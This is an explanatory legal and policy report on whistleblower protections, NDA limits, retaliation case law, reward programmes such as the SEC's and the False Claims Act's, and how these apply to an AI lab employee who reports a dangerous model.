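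Other agencies have taken similar positions. In 2016 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles many federal whistleblower complaints, said it would not approve settlements that discourage further whistleblowing, according to the National Law Review. In January 2025 OSHA and the Justice Department warned employers about NDAs that deter reports of antitrust crimes. O'Melveny's *DOJ and OSHA Target NDAs that Undermine Whistleblower Protection Laws* (2025) explains that such an NDA could count against a company when prosecutors decide on charges or sentencing.

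The trade secret immunity comes from the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It lets an employee disclose a trade secret, directly or through someone else, to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official, but only in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The employee may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, campaign groups or foreign regulators.

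The act requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts. An employer that leaves it out can still sue an employee for taking a trade secret but can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from her, so the incentive to comply is fairly weak. The immunity is from liability under trade secret law, and the act doesn't explicitly address claims for breach of an NDA. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open.

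The laws that followed #MeToo mostly concern harassment and discrimination. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 stops courts from enforcing NDAs and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault. It covers only agreements made before the dispute arose, so a victim can still agree to silence in a settlement. State laws often go further, and Stanford Law School (2026) counts at least sixteen states that restrict secret settlements.

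Some victims want secrecy, and employers may pay more for it, so a complete ban could hurt some of the people it is meant to help. But the lawyers Gough interviewed in New Jersey said the state's law had not made settlements rarer or harder to reach.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since January 2022, covers every kind of harassment and discrimination that state employment law forbids. The parties who settle such a claim can keep the amount secret, but generally not the facts. The act also requires a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement to state that the employee remains free to discuss conduct she reasonably believes is unlawful, and the employer must give her at least five business days to consult a lawyer. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that doesn't involve unlawful acts at work.

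The National Labor Relations Board protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together over their working conditions. In February 2023 it ruled against a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, that had offered 11 employees severance pay on condition that they keep the terms secret and not disparage the hospital. The board held that merely offering such broad terms was illegal. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but declined to rule on the board's wider reasoning. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that explained how to apply the decision.

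This did not overturn the decision, which still stood at the end of 2025. By then the Senate had confirmed new members, giving Republicans a majority, and boards often reverse their predecessors' rulings. An employee who receives such an offer in late 2026 would need to check whether the ruling still applies. It never covered supervisors or managers, and it concerns working conditions more than the safety of a company's products.

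None of these rules would clearly help an engineer whose employer lawfully releases a model that can assist with biological weapons. California's act and the trade secret immunity protect only speech about unlawful conduct, and she would not find out whether the public policy doctrine excused her until after she had broken her NDA.

### Recent limits in the United Kingdom

British law would give her a better argument. Since 1999, a contract term has been void if it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. A report that someone's health or safety is in danger can qualify even if no one has broken the law, but the worker must make it to a suitable recipient.

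Recent changes in Britain, like those in the United States, mostly concern people who have been mistreated. Since October 2025, an NDA in England and Wales can't stop victims of crime from telling certain people about the crime, such as the police, a lawyer, a support service or close family. The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further by voiding any term that stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. Parliament left the start date and the exceptions to later regulations. One likely exception is for workers who ask for an NDA themselves, which employers could exploit unless the rules ensure the request really comes from the worker.

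## What general whistleblower law protects

Even if an NDA can't lawfully stop an employee from making a report, she may still lose her job for making it. In nearly all of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower statutes forbid employers from dismissing employees for certain kinds of report, and usually from punishing them in lesser ways. No general federal whistleblower statute covers the private sector. LawAI describes a patchwork in which railway workers and food-plant workers, for example, have their own federal laws, while many other employees depend on state statutes or judge-made rules.

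### Six questions about any statute

Whether a law protects a particular report depends on the answers to six questions:

1. **Who is covered?** Some laws protect only employees, while others include contractors, volunteers or job applicants.
2. **What can the report be about?** It may have to concern fraud, a breach of any law, or a danger to the public.
3. **How sure must the person be?** Most laws ask for a reasonable belief, so an honest mistake doesn't always remove protection.
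4. **Who can receive it?** A law may protect a report to a regulator but not the same report to a newspaper.
5. **What proof links the report to the punishment?** Employers usually give some other reason for a dismissal.
6. **What is the remedy?** The employee may get her job back, lost pay or other compensation.

An employee normally needs a satisfactory answer to each of the first five questions before she gets to the sixth.

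The table applies these questions to five laws. California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the most important for AI staff because most frontier developers are headquartered there. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act dates from 1998.

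| | California § 1102.5 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank | EU directive | UK act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Public and private employees | Staff of publicly traded companies and their contractors | People who report to the SEC | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, applicants | Employees and some other workers, such as agency staff |
| **Subject** | Breach of any law or regulation | Fraud and breaches of SEC rules | Breach of securities law | Breach of EU law in listed areas | Crime, breach of a legal duty, danger to health or safety, and some other harms |
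| **Belief** | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds to think it true | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest |
| **Recipient** | Government, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Federal agency, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | SEC, in writing | Employer or authority; the public on certain conditions | Employer or regulator; others on stricter conditions |
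| **Proof** | Report was a contributing factor | Report was a contributing factor | Punishment was "because of" the report | Employer must justify the punishment | Report was the main reason for a dismissal |
| **Remedy** | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, back pay, special damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees | Full compensation under national law | Compensation with no upper limit |

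### Who can report, and what they can report

California's statute is broad. Its current text, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), protects employees who report as part of their job, so it would cover the internal auditors whom Near and Miceli counted as whistleblowers. It also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she has made a report or may make one. A company that fires an engineer because it mistakenly believes she tipped off a regulator may therefore still have broken the law. Employees can also refuse to take part in illegal activity.

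The statute's main weakness in whom it protects is that it covers employees but not independent contractors. An AI developer may hire outside specialists to look for dangerous capabilities in a model. LawAI thinks any AI whistleblower law should protect these people, including unpaid ones, because they are well placed to discover new risks. The EU directive already covers contractors and volunteers, but only for reports of breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, data protection and public health.

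All five laws can protect an employee who is wrong about the facts, as long as her belief was reasonable, and none requires a pure motive. Since 2013 a British whistleblower acting in bad faith has been able to win her case, though the tribunal can reduce her compensation by up to a quarter. This matters because, as Beri and Baker found, many famous whistleblowers had both a moral motive and a grudge.

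An employee with an otherwise strong case can lose it by reporting to the wrong person. In 2007 two Boeing auditors talked to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's controls over financial reporting, and Boeing fired them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that Sarbanes-Oxley didn't protect them, because the act lists who may receive a report and journalists aren't on the list. California's statute has a similar list.

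European law sometimes protects disclosure to the press. Under the EU directive, a person can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger, that the authority would do nothing, or that she would suffer retaliation for reporting to it. Under British law, a worker must usually have told her employer or a regulator first, unless she reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this requirement for "exceptionally serious" failures, but in all cases she must not be acting for personal gain, and going to the press must have been reasonable in the circumstances.

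### Digital Realty and the employee who told only his managers

Protection under Dodd-Frank can depend on one definition. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company, until 2014. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he told senior managers about possible breaches of securities law, and the company fired him. He hadn't told the SEC. He also hadn't filed the administrative complaint that Sarbanes-Oxley requires within 180 days, so he sued under Dodd-Frank.

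The Dodd-Frank Act forbids retaliation for several kinds of report, including internal reports that Sarbanes-Oxley protects. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers argued that applying this definition would leave very little of the act's protection for internal reports, and two lower courts agreed with him. SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* records that the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in February 2018. The Court applied Congress's definition, which it thought suited the act's purpose of encouraging people to report to the SEC.

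WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Articulates Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Definition* explains that Dodd-Frank now protects an employee from retaliation only if she reported to the SEC before it happened. If she did, the act can also protect what she says inside the company. For example, if she writes to the SEC and then her manager fires her for raising the problem with him, she can sue even if he never knew about the letter. If he fires her before she writes to the SEC, she has no claim under Dodd-Frank, even if she planned to write.

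The ruling therefore favours people who report externally first, although most employees do the opposite. National Law Review reports that about 85 per cent of people who had received SEC awards by then had first raised their concerns internally. All of them eventually contacted the SEC, but under the Court's reading, Dodd-Frank would not have protected any who lost their jobs before doing so.

Sarbanes-Oxley can still protect employees of publicly traded companies who report internally, if they act quickly enough, but it usually doesn't cover employees of private companies. In California, private-company employees can rely on section 1102.5 instead, because it protects reports of federal statutory violations, including violations of securities law.

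### Proving that the report led to the punishment

Few managers admit that they fired someone for blowing the whistle, and many whistleblowers, like most employees, have at some point given their employers another reason to complain. The outcome of a retaliation case can therefore depend on what each side has to prove.

Wallen Lawson looked after the stock of PPG Architectural Finishes, a paint manufacturer, in home improvement stores in Southern California. In 2017, he said, his supervisor Clarence Moore began ordering him to mistint slow-selling paint, which meant mixing it to a shade the customer hadn't ordered. The store would have to sell the spoiled paint at a deep discount, and PPG could avoid buying back unsold stock. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline anonymously and told Moore directly that he wouldn't do it. PPG investigated and eventually told Moore to stop,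 but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson had been missing his sales targets and was on a performance improvement plan. Some months later, Moore and his boss recommended firing Lawson, and PPG did.

The trial judge used a test from *McDonnell Douglas*, a 1973 discrimination case. The employee first has to present enough evidence to suggest retaliation. The employer then gives a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee has to prove it is a pretext. Lawson failed at the last step because his poor sales were real, so the judge dismissed the claim without a trial.

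That test assumes that a dismissal has one true reason. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the state's legislature had replaced the test in 2003, in an amendment that some courts had overlooked for nearly two decades. An employee has to show only that retaliation was more likely than not a contributing factor. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

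Lawson could therefore win even if PPG was truly unhappy with his sales, if his complaints had also played a part in his firing and PPG couldn't show that it would have fired him anyway. The ruling didn't decide whether his complaints had played a part. PPG warned that the easier test would send too many weak claims to trial. Kruger replied that employers could still try to prove before trial that they would have made the same decision, and that objections to the standard should go to the legislature.

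California has since made some cases easier still for employees. Under a neighbouring section of the Labor Code, a court presumes in favour of the employee's claim if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the protected activity. The employer can rebut this presumption, or avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

Sarbanes-Oxley has almost the same two-stage test as California, but courts can still disagree about it, as Trevor Murray's case shows. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were his own independent views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. The supervisor told him not to alienate them. UBS fired him in February 2012, shortly after a strong performance review.

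A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that he needed to prove "retaliatory intent". In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Court took "retaliatory intent" to mean something like hostility and found no such requirement in the act. An employer that treats someone worse because of her report has discriminated against her, even if it bears her no ill will. For instance, a manager who likes a whistleblower might still move her out of a job because clients find her awkward.

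Kruger had accepted in her opinion that a California employee must prove retaliatory intent. If she meant only that the report had to be one of the employer's reasons, the two courts may not disagree much.

The new rule has not yet helped Murray. In February 2025 the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again, this time because the judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that tends to affect a decision "in any way". The appeals court thought this instruction let jurors find against UBS without proof that Murray's report "actually did" lead to his firing, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). Murray argued that the ruling made the Second Circuit an outlier and would stop employees from relying on evidence such as close timing, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear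 the case that November, almost fourteen years after he lost his job.

His complaint about an outlier has some merit. Kruger's opinion approvingly quotes the same broad definition from a federal appeals court in the West. An employee in New York may now have to prove more than an employee in San Francisco does under the same federal act. The dispute also affects people outside finance, because whistleblower laws in several other industries use the same test.

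### What a successful claim is worth

Whistleblower laws mostly compensate people after they have been punished. Dodd-Frank is the most generous of the American statutes in the table. An employee who wins can get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs, according to the statutory text that Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto reproduce. She can also sue directly in federal court, and may have several years to do so, while an employee who uses Sarbanes-Oxley has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

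In California, an employee can sue for damages, and the court can award her lawyers' fees. The employer may also owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, a small amount for a large technology company. The neighbouring section of the code allows reinstatement, but an employee may not want to return to a manager who fired her.

In Britain, a dismissed worker can ask a tribunal to keep her contract running until the full hearing if she applies within seven days and seems likely to win. The EU directive also requires member states to provide interim relief. Someone with a mortgage and no salary may find such relief more useful than the chance of a larger award several years later.

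### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank protect employees who report violations of law, but not those who report a grave danger that no law forbids, even if they are right about the danger and report it discreetly. LawAI considers this the most important gap in California's statute.

There is a reasonable case for protecting only reports of violations. Courts are more used to deciding whether someone had good reason to think a company broke a rule than to judging engineering risks. Without this limit, an employee who loses an argument about a lawful product could turn it into a lawsuit. Elected legislatures also decide which risks companies can take, and businesses should arguably be able to rely on those decisions.

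Legislatures usually regulate a danger after they have learned about it. With a new technology, a few employees may be the first to learn of a danger, and the law protects them least when nobody has yet written any rules. The absence of a rule also doesn't mean that a legislature has considered the risk and accepted it.

Some statutes protect reports of sufficiently serious dangers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers civil servants who reasonably believe they are disclosing evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois law protects private employees too, and requires only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses such a danger to employees or the public. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives the example of the federal railway law, which protects good-faith reports of a hazardous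 safety or security condition. British law goes further in one respect by covering a likely danger to the health or safety of a single person.

The words "substantial and specific" exclude general unease. In 1978, when Congress was considering the federal standard, a Senate committee said it would protect, for example, a nuclear engineer who says that a particular reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who says that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment.

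Courts have since decided cases that fall between these two. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. She lost her job. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law protected her warning, after considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be.

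An employee who says that her AI company is moving too fast is making a complaint like that of the official at the environmental agency. If she reports a test result for a named model, her disclosure is closer to the one about the reactor's cooling system. But a model that can help make a weapon harms nobody until someone uses it for that purpose, and a court might find the likelihood and timing of that harm hard to judge. A "substantial and specific" standard would therefore help her but wouldn't guarantee protection.

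The federal act also places few limits on who can receive a report. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling overnight missions to save money, shortly after warning marshals about a possible hijacking plot. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, then told a reporter. The agency reversed the cancellations after members of Congress protested, but later fired MacLean for disclosing sensitive information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for him because the disclosure was prohibited only by the agency's regulations, not by a statute. If a private company could remove protection through its own rules, it could do so by adopting a confidentiality policy.

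One compromise would protect reports of dangers that break no law only when the company has violated its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold read the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* as suggesting this, and they advised against it. A strict policy would give staff more protected grounds for complaint than a vague one, so companies would have an incentive to keep their policies vague. Bullock and Arnold recommended the federal wording instead, along with a secure government office or hotline to receive the reports.

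### A tester's report under the general laws

In the earlier example, an AI company releases a model after a test shows that it can help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose that the company is private and based in California, and that the tester is a salaried employee. The company has not lied to investors or customers, and no one, including the tester, has reason to think it has broken a law. The answers below describe how general laws treat her, though AI-specific statutes could change some of them.

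**She tells her manager.** Section 1102.5 covers employees' reports to a manager, and her belief is reasonable, but her claim fails because her report doesn't concern a violation. Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't apply because the company isn't publicly traded and she isn't reporting fraud, and Dodd-Frank doesn't apply because no securities law is involved. The company could fire her for raising the matter. In Illinois, state law would protect the same conversation if a court accepted the danger as substantial and specific. In Britain, she would very probably have made a protected disclosure, because she reasonably believes that people's safety is in danger.

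**She tells a state agency.** The agency is an acceptable recipient under section 1102.5, but the subject of her report is still a problem. She may also be in more trouble for taking information outside the company. The federal trade secret immunity wouldn't cover her, because she suspects no violation, and section 1102.5 exempts employers' actions against staff who breach trade secret confidentiality. She might therefore leave out the technical details, which would make her warning harder for the agency to check. Illinois law would again give her a better chance.

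**She tells a journalist.** None of the three American statutes in the table would protect her, and neither would the Illinois law, which doesn't list the press among its recipients. Only British law might protect her. A court would ask whether the danger was exceptionally serious, or whether she had a good enough reason to go to the press, and then whether she had acted reasonably. Her sending the test's conclusions would be much easier to defend than publishing the requests that produced the dangerous answers.

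Her lawyer might try the common law, the rules that judges have developed. California's courts let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a fundamental public policy, but the policy must come from a constitution, statute or regulation. In 1998 the state's supreme court allowed such a claim by Richard Green, an inspector who said he had lost his job after objecting that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts. His claim relied on federal aviation safety regulations. The tester could cite the laws against biological weapons, but these don't clearly forbid a company to release a general-purpose model that someone might misuse. LawAI warns that even a good lawyer would struggle to predict the result of such a claim before the employee speaks out.

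She could be much better protected if the company had assured investors that the model couldn't help with weapons, and she reasonably believed that this was securities fraud. Section 1102.5 would then protect her for reporting it to her manager or a government agency, even if she turned out to be mistaken. Dodd-Frank would also protect her if she reported it to the SEC in writing before the company retaliated. Neither law would protect her for telling the journalist.

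## Whether protection and rewards increase reporting

The tester in the last example would have a better legal case in Illinois or Britain than in California. The public benefits from this only if it makes people like her more likely to report.

Researchers can't tell whether a new law made employees more willing to report wrongdoing just by counting reports before and after it. As Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) point out in *Whistleblower Protection*, if the number doesn't change, the law may have failed, or employees may have become more willing to report and employers, knowing this, may have behaved better. More convincing studies use a change in the risks or payoffs of reporting that doesn't affect the amount of wrongdoing, or create such a change in a laboratory.

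### When losing a job costs less

American states set their own unemployment benefits and sometimes raise them sharply. A worker who might lose her job for complaining then has less to fear, even though whistleblower law has not changed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, used such increases to study complaints about workplace safety.

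When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace complaints with the safety regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, so the extra complaints were not mostly groundless. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found the effect mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring.

A seminar version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. This is an extrapolation, because no law does that and unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage for a limited time.

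The change in this study came before people decided whether to report, unlike in the federal employee survey. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that fear of losing their jobs keeps some people from reporting hazards, at least those that existing safety rules cover and an inspector can check.

### Protection for any report, true or false

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested whistleblower protection in an experiment with 600 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of four. An employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a third party, who had no decisions to make. An employee decided whether to report the employer if he broke the rule and whether to report him if he didn't. A prosecutor who received a report chose whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed whether the employer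 had broken the rule. A guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points.

At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing. Half the employees, chosen at random each round, were unproductive, and the employer did better by replacing them.

The table compares three versions of the game. In one, the employee had no protection from dismissal. In another, any report protected her. In the last, a report protected her only if an investigation confirmed it.

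| | No protection | Any report protects | Only a confirmed report protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reports, productive employees** | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| **True reports, unproductive employees** | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| **False reports, productive employees** | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| **False reports, unproductive employees** | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| **Reports that prosecutors investigated** | 93% | 65% | 79% |
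| **Employers breaking the rule, productive employee** | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| **Employers breaking the rule, unproductive employee** | 38% | 39% | 20% |

Protecting every report made employees more willing to report real wrongdoing, and much more willing to report wrongdoing that hadn't happened. Unproductive employees had the strongest reason to do this, because without protection they almost always lost their jobs. The employer had really broken the rule in 71 per cent of reported cases without protection, but in only 58 per cent when any report gave protection. Prosecutors investigated fewer reports, and employers did not break the rule any less often. (The apparent rise from 42 to 56 per cent could be chance.)

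In a laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting only confirmed reports removed most of the false ones and kept most of the true ones. They don't recommend it as a policy, because confirmation can take years outside a laboratory. They mention a German nurse who correctly reported her employer and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favour. Investigators also make mistakes, and employers broke the rule more often when the researchers let investigations miss 30 per cent of the wrongdoing.

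The middle version of the game was much more generous than any of the laws described earlier. A single report made an employee impossible to dismiss, whereas PPG could still try to prove that it would have fired Wallen Lawson anyway. The rules also had the students accept every report as reasonable, and a false report carried no penalty. The 81 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how many real employees would lie. But the same mechanism could operate more weakly in a real agency, because investigators who receive many poor reports and can't easily identify them may neglect some good ones.

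### What a report might cost an engineer

How much protection is worth to an employee depends on what she could lose. Suppose she considers only money. The expected cost of reporting is then roughly

p × (S + E − q × d × R)

where p is the chance that she is fired for reporting, S is the salary she would lose, and E is the equity she would lose. R is the amount a court would award if she won, q is her chance of winning, and d is what a dollar paid on that date is worth to her now.

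The numbers in this example are invented. Two engineers each have a 30 per cent chance of being fired if they report. If fired, each would lose $200,000 in salary before finding another job and would have a 50 per cent chance of winning a retaliation case. Any award would arrive after four years, and they value a dollar received then at 80 cents today. The first engineer has no equity, while the second has $2 million of unvested equity, meaning shares she will receive only if she stays at the company for a set time.

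If the court can award only lost salary, that award is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $80,000 at the moment of dismissal. The first engineer's expected cost is therefore 0.3 × ($200,000 − $80,000) = $36,000. The table gives the results under several rules.

| | No equity | $2 million of unvested equity |
|---|---|---|
| **No legal remedy** | $60,000 | $660,000 |
| **Court repays salary** | $36,000 | $636,000 |
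| **Court repays twice the salary** | $12,000 | $612,000 |
| **Court repays salary and equity** | $36,000 | $396,000 |
| **Court repays salary, and the chance of being fired falls to 10 per cent** | $12,000 | $212,000 |

Repaying lost salary reduces the first engineer's expected cost by 40 per cent but the second's by less than 4 per cent. Even the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank would make little difference to the second engineer. She would gain much more from anything that made dismissal less likely, such as a way to report without her employer finding out.

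Some laws also let a court award other losses, which might include equity. She would still have to show what shares in a private company would have been worth and that she would have stayed long enough to receive them. Reinstatement could restore her shares more directly, if she could stand to go back. The calculation also leaves out lawyers' fees, stress and colleagues' reactions, which would give her more reason not to report, and her conscience, which might lead her to report anyway.

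### Rewards under the False Claims Act

A reward can compensate a whistleblower for losses that a retaliation claim doesn't cover. The False Claims Act, passed in 1863 after suppliers defrauded the Union Army, created the oldest large American reward programme. A private person who knows that a company has cheated the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The court keeps the lawsuit secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to join. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, or 25 to 30 per cent if the department didn't join.

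Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied 5,138 of these lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions made suing more lucrative in some parts of the country. In 2002, for example, one court held that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint, which raised a whistleblower's potential reward because she receives a share of the total. The researchers compared the change in district courts bound by each decision with the change in other district courts.

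The courts with higher rewards received 6.9 per cent more whistleblower lawsuits. The average district court received just under three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra lawsuit every five years. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average case, and the share of cases it joined and the share that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3 per cent. Lawsuits that the department filed without a whistleblower changed much less, so it is unlikely that the department had simply become more active in those places.

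The study also suggests that whistleblowers fare better afterwards than the roughly 20 fraud cases behind the 82 per cent retaliation figure indicate. Retaliation was still common, and 37 per cent of the employees who had first complained internally said their employer had fired them. But the 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could trace online went about a year between jobs on average, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the old one.

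Dey and colleagues estimated whistleblowers' lost income by comparing them with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. They put the long-term loss at up to 8.6 per cent, or about $6,500 a year. They couldn't see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same neighbourhood would show little or no loss.

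Dey and colleagues estimate the average expected reward at about $140,000, based on an 18.5 per cent chance of a settlement, an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 per cent share. That would cover more than twenty years of the estimated income loss, before lawyers' fees and tax. But most whistleblowers receive nothing, and those who are paid wait about four years on average. Dey and colleagues think the reward may be too small to persuade senior managers to sue. It may also be too small for an engineer with a lot of unvested equity.

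### The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In the year to September 2026 it received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Annual totals vary widely. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives more than $60 million for 48 people, while its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) gives more than $255 million for 47, two of whom shared about $98 million.

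These figures, which supporters often cite as proof that rewards work, show that the SEC finds some tips very useful, but they can't show how many people would have reported without the money. An award may also come years after the tip that led to it, so dividing 65 awards by 26,000 tips doesn't give a whistleblower's chance of success.

Awards also depend on how actively the SEC enforces the law. In the 2026 financial year it obtained orders for about $1.1 billion, roughly 59 per cent less than an adjusted total of $2.7 billion the year before, according to a second Legal 500 article, *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). If that continues, there will be less money for future whistleblowers to earn a share of.

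### False reports, conscience and internal channels

Critics worry that rewards attract false or opportunistic reports. Many reports are weak. Fewer than 30 per cent of the False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement, and Dey and colleagues think most of the others lacked merit or strong enough evidence. Two people sent the SEC about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips it received in the 2025 financial year. The agency barred five people from the programme that year for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards.

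Yet when rewards rose under the False Claims Act, the average case seems to have become slightly stronger. Different incentives can explain why this result differs from the Hamburg experiment's. In the experiment's middle version, an employee got protection as soon as she filed a report, whether or not it was true. A whistleblower who sues under the False Claims Act is paid only if the government recovers money, so she may spend years on a bad case and receive nothing.

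Rewards might also tempt an employee to wait while a fraud grows, or to take part in it and report it later. The SEC can reduce an award for either. In fiscal year 2025, it reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

Beri and Baker argue that an agency can tolerate many false tips as long as they rarely lead to penalties. If innocent companies often had to pay fines, they would have less reason to obey the law. This answers the worry about wrongful punishment well, but staff still have to read the tips, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has had only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

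*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested whether payment crowds out moral motives. Someone who would have reported a danger out of conscience might hesitate if colleagues could say she did it for the money. In the laboratory experiment, people could report a manager's fraud for money, and in some versions they also faced the approval or disapproval of others. Rewards increased reporting and didn't substantially weaken the effect of social judgement. Social judgement encouraged reporting when observers understood the harm the fraud did, and discouraged it when they didn't. Reporting a dangerous AI model may be closer to the second case, because outsiders can seldom judge the harm for themselves.

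Other experiments have given different answers. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that rewards make people more likely to report but found conflicting evidence on crowding out. In the False Claims Act study, larger rewards produced more lawsuits overall, so they can't have put off more people than they attracted. But the act already paid whistleblowers before the court decisions, so the study couldn't detect people who are put off by any payment at all.

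Dey and colleagues found no sign that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the government. Companies also complain that this happens when a manager could have fixed the problem sooner. After rewards rose, the share of lawsuits in which employees had first complained internally stayed about the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, which rules out a large drop among these cases. The researchers couldn't see complaints that managers resolved before anyone sued.

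The design of a programme probably affects whether employees report internally. The SEC doesn't require an employee to report internally, but it can increase her award if she does. The *Digital Realty* ruling discourages internal reporting.

### Do internal hotlines help?

In the False Claims Act cases, more than half the employee whistleblowers had complained to their employer first. They mostly went to their supervisor or top management, and only 2 to 4 per cent used a hotline. About 60 per cent of those who complained internally said the company had ignored them, and only 6 per cent said it had opened an investigation. Like the lists of famous whistleblowers, these figures largely leave out complaints that employers dealt with properly.

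In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch used records from a company that runs hotlines for many American firms. Firms with more internal reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines later. Managers may have learned of problems in time to fix them, or employees may report more at well-run firms, which would get into less trouble anyway. As in Edmondson's hospital units, a high number of reports can be a good sign, but neither study shows that installing a hotline would prevent a lawsuit.

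Research by Eugene Soltes, cited by Dey and colleagues, found obstacles to reporting through hotlines at 20 per cent of 250 firms, such as wrong telephone numbers and broken websites. Government rewards can only influence employees who know about them, and *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees are often unaware of government whistleblowing programmes or unsure whether the regulator will investigate.

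### A proposed office for AI whistleblowers

Beri and Baker drew on their 30 cases and on the finance programmes to propose an office for the whole AI industry. It would investigate tips, including anonymous ones sent through a lawyer or a secure website, and advise people who weren't sure whether they had seen a violation. The office would need enough staff to examine tips properly, and should publicize itself to employees.

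Whistleblowers would receive a share of any resulting sanction, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI unless the sanctions are very large, because staff may be giving up unusually well-paid careers. They mention OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The award should always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the profit.

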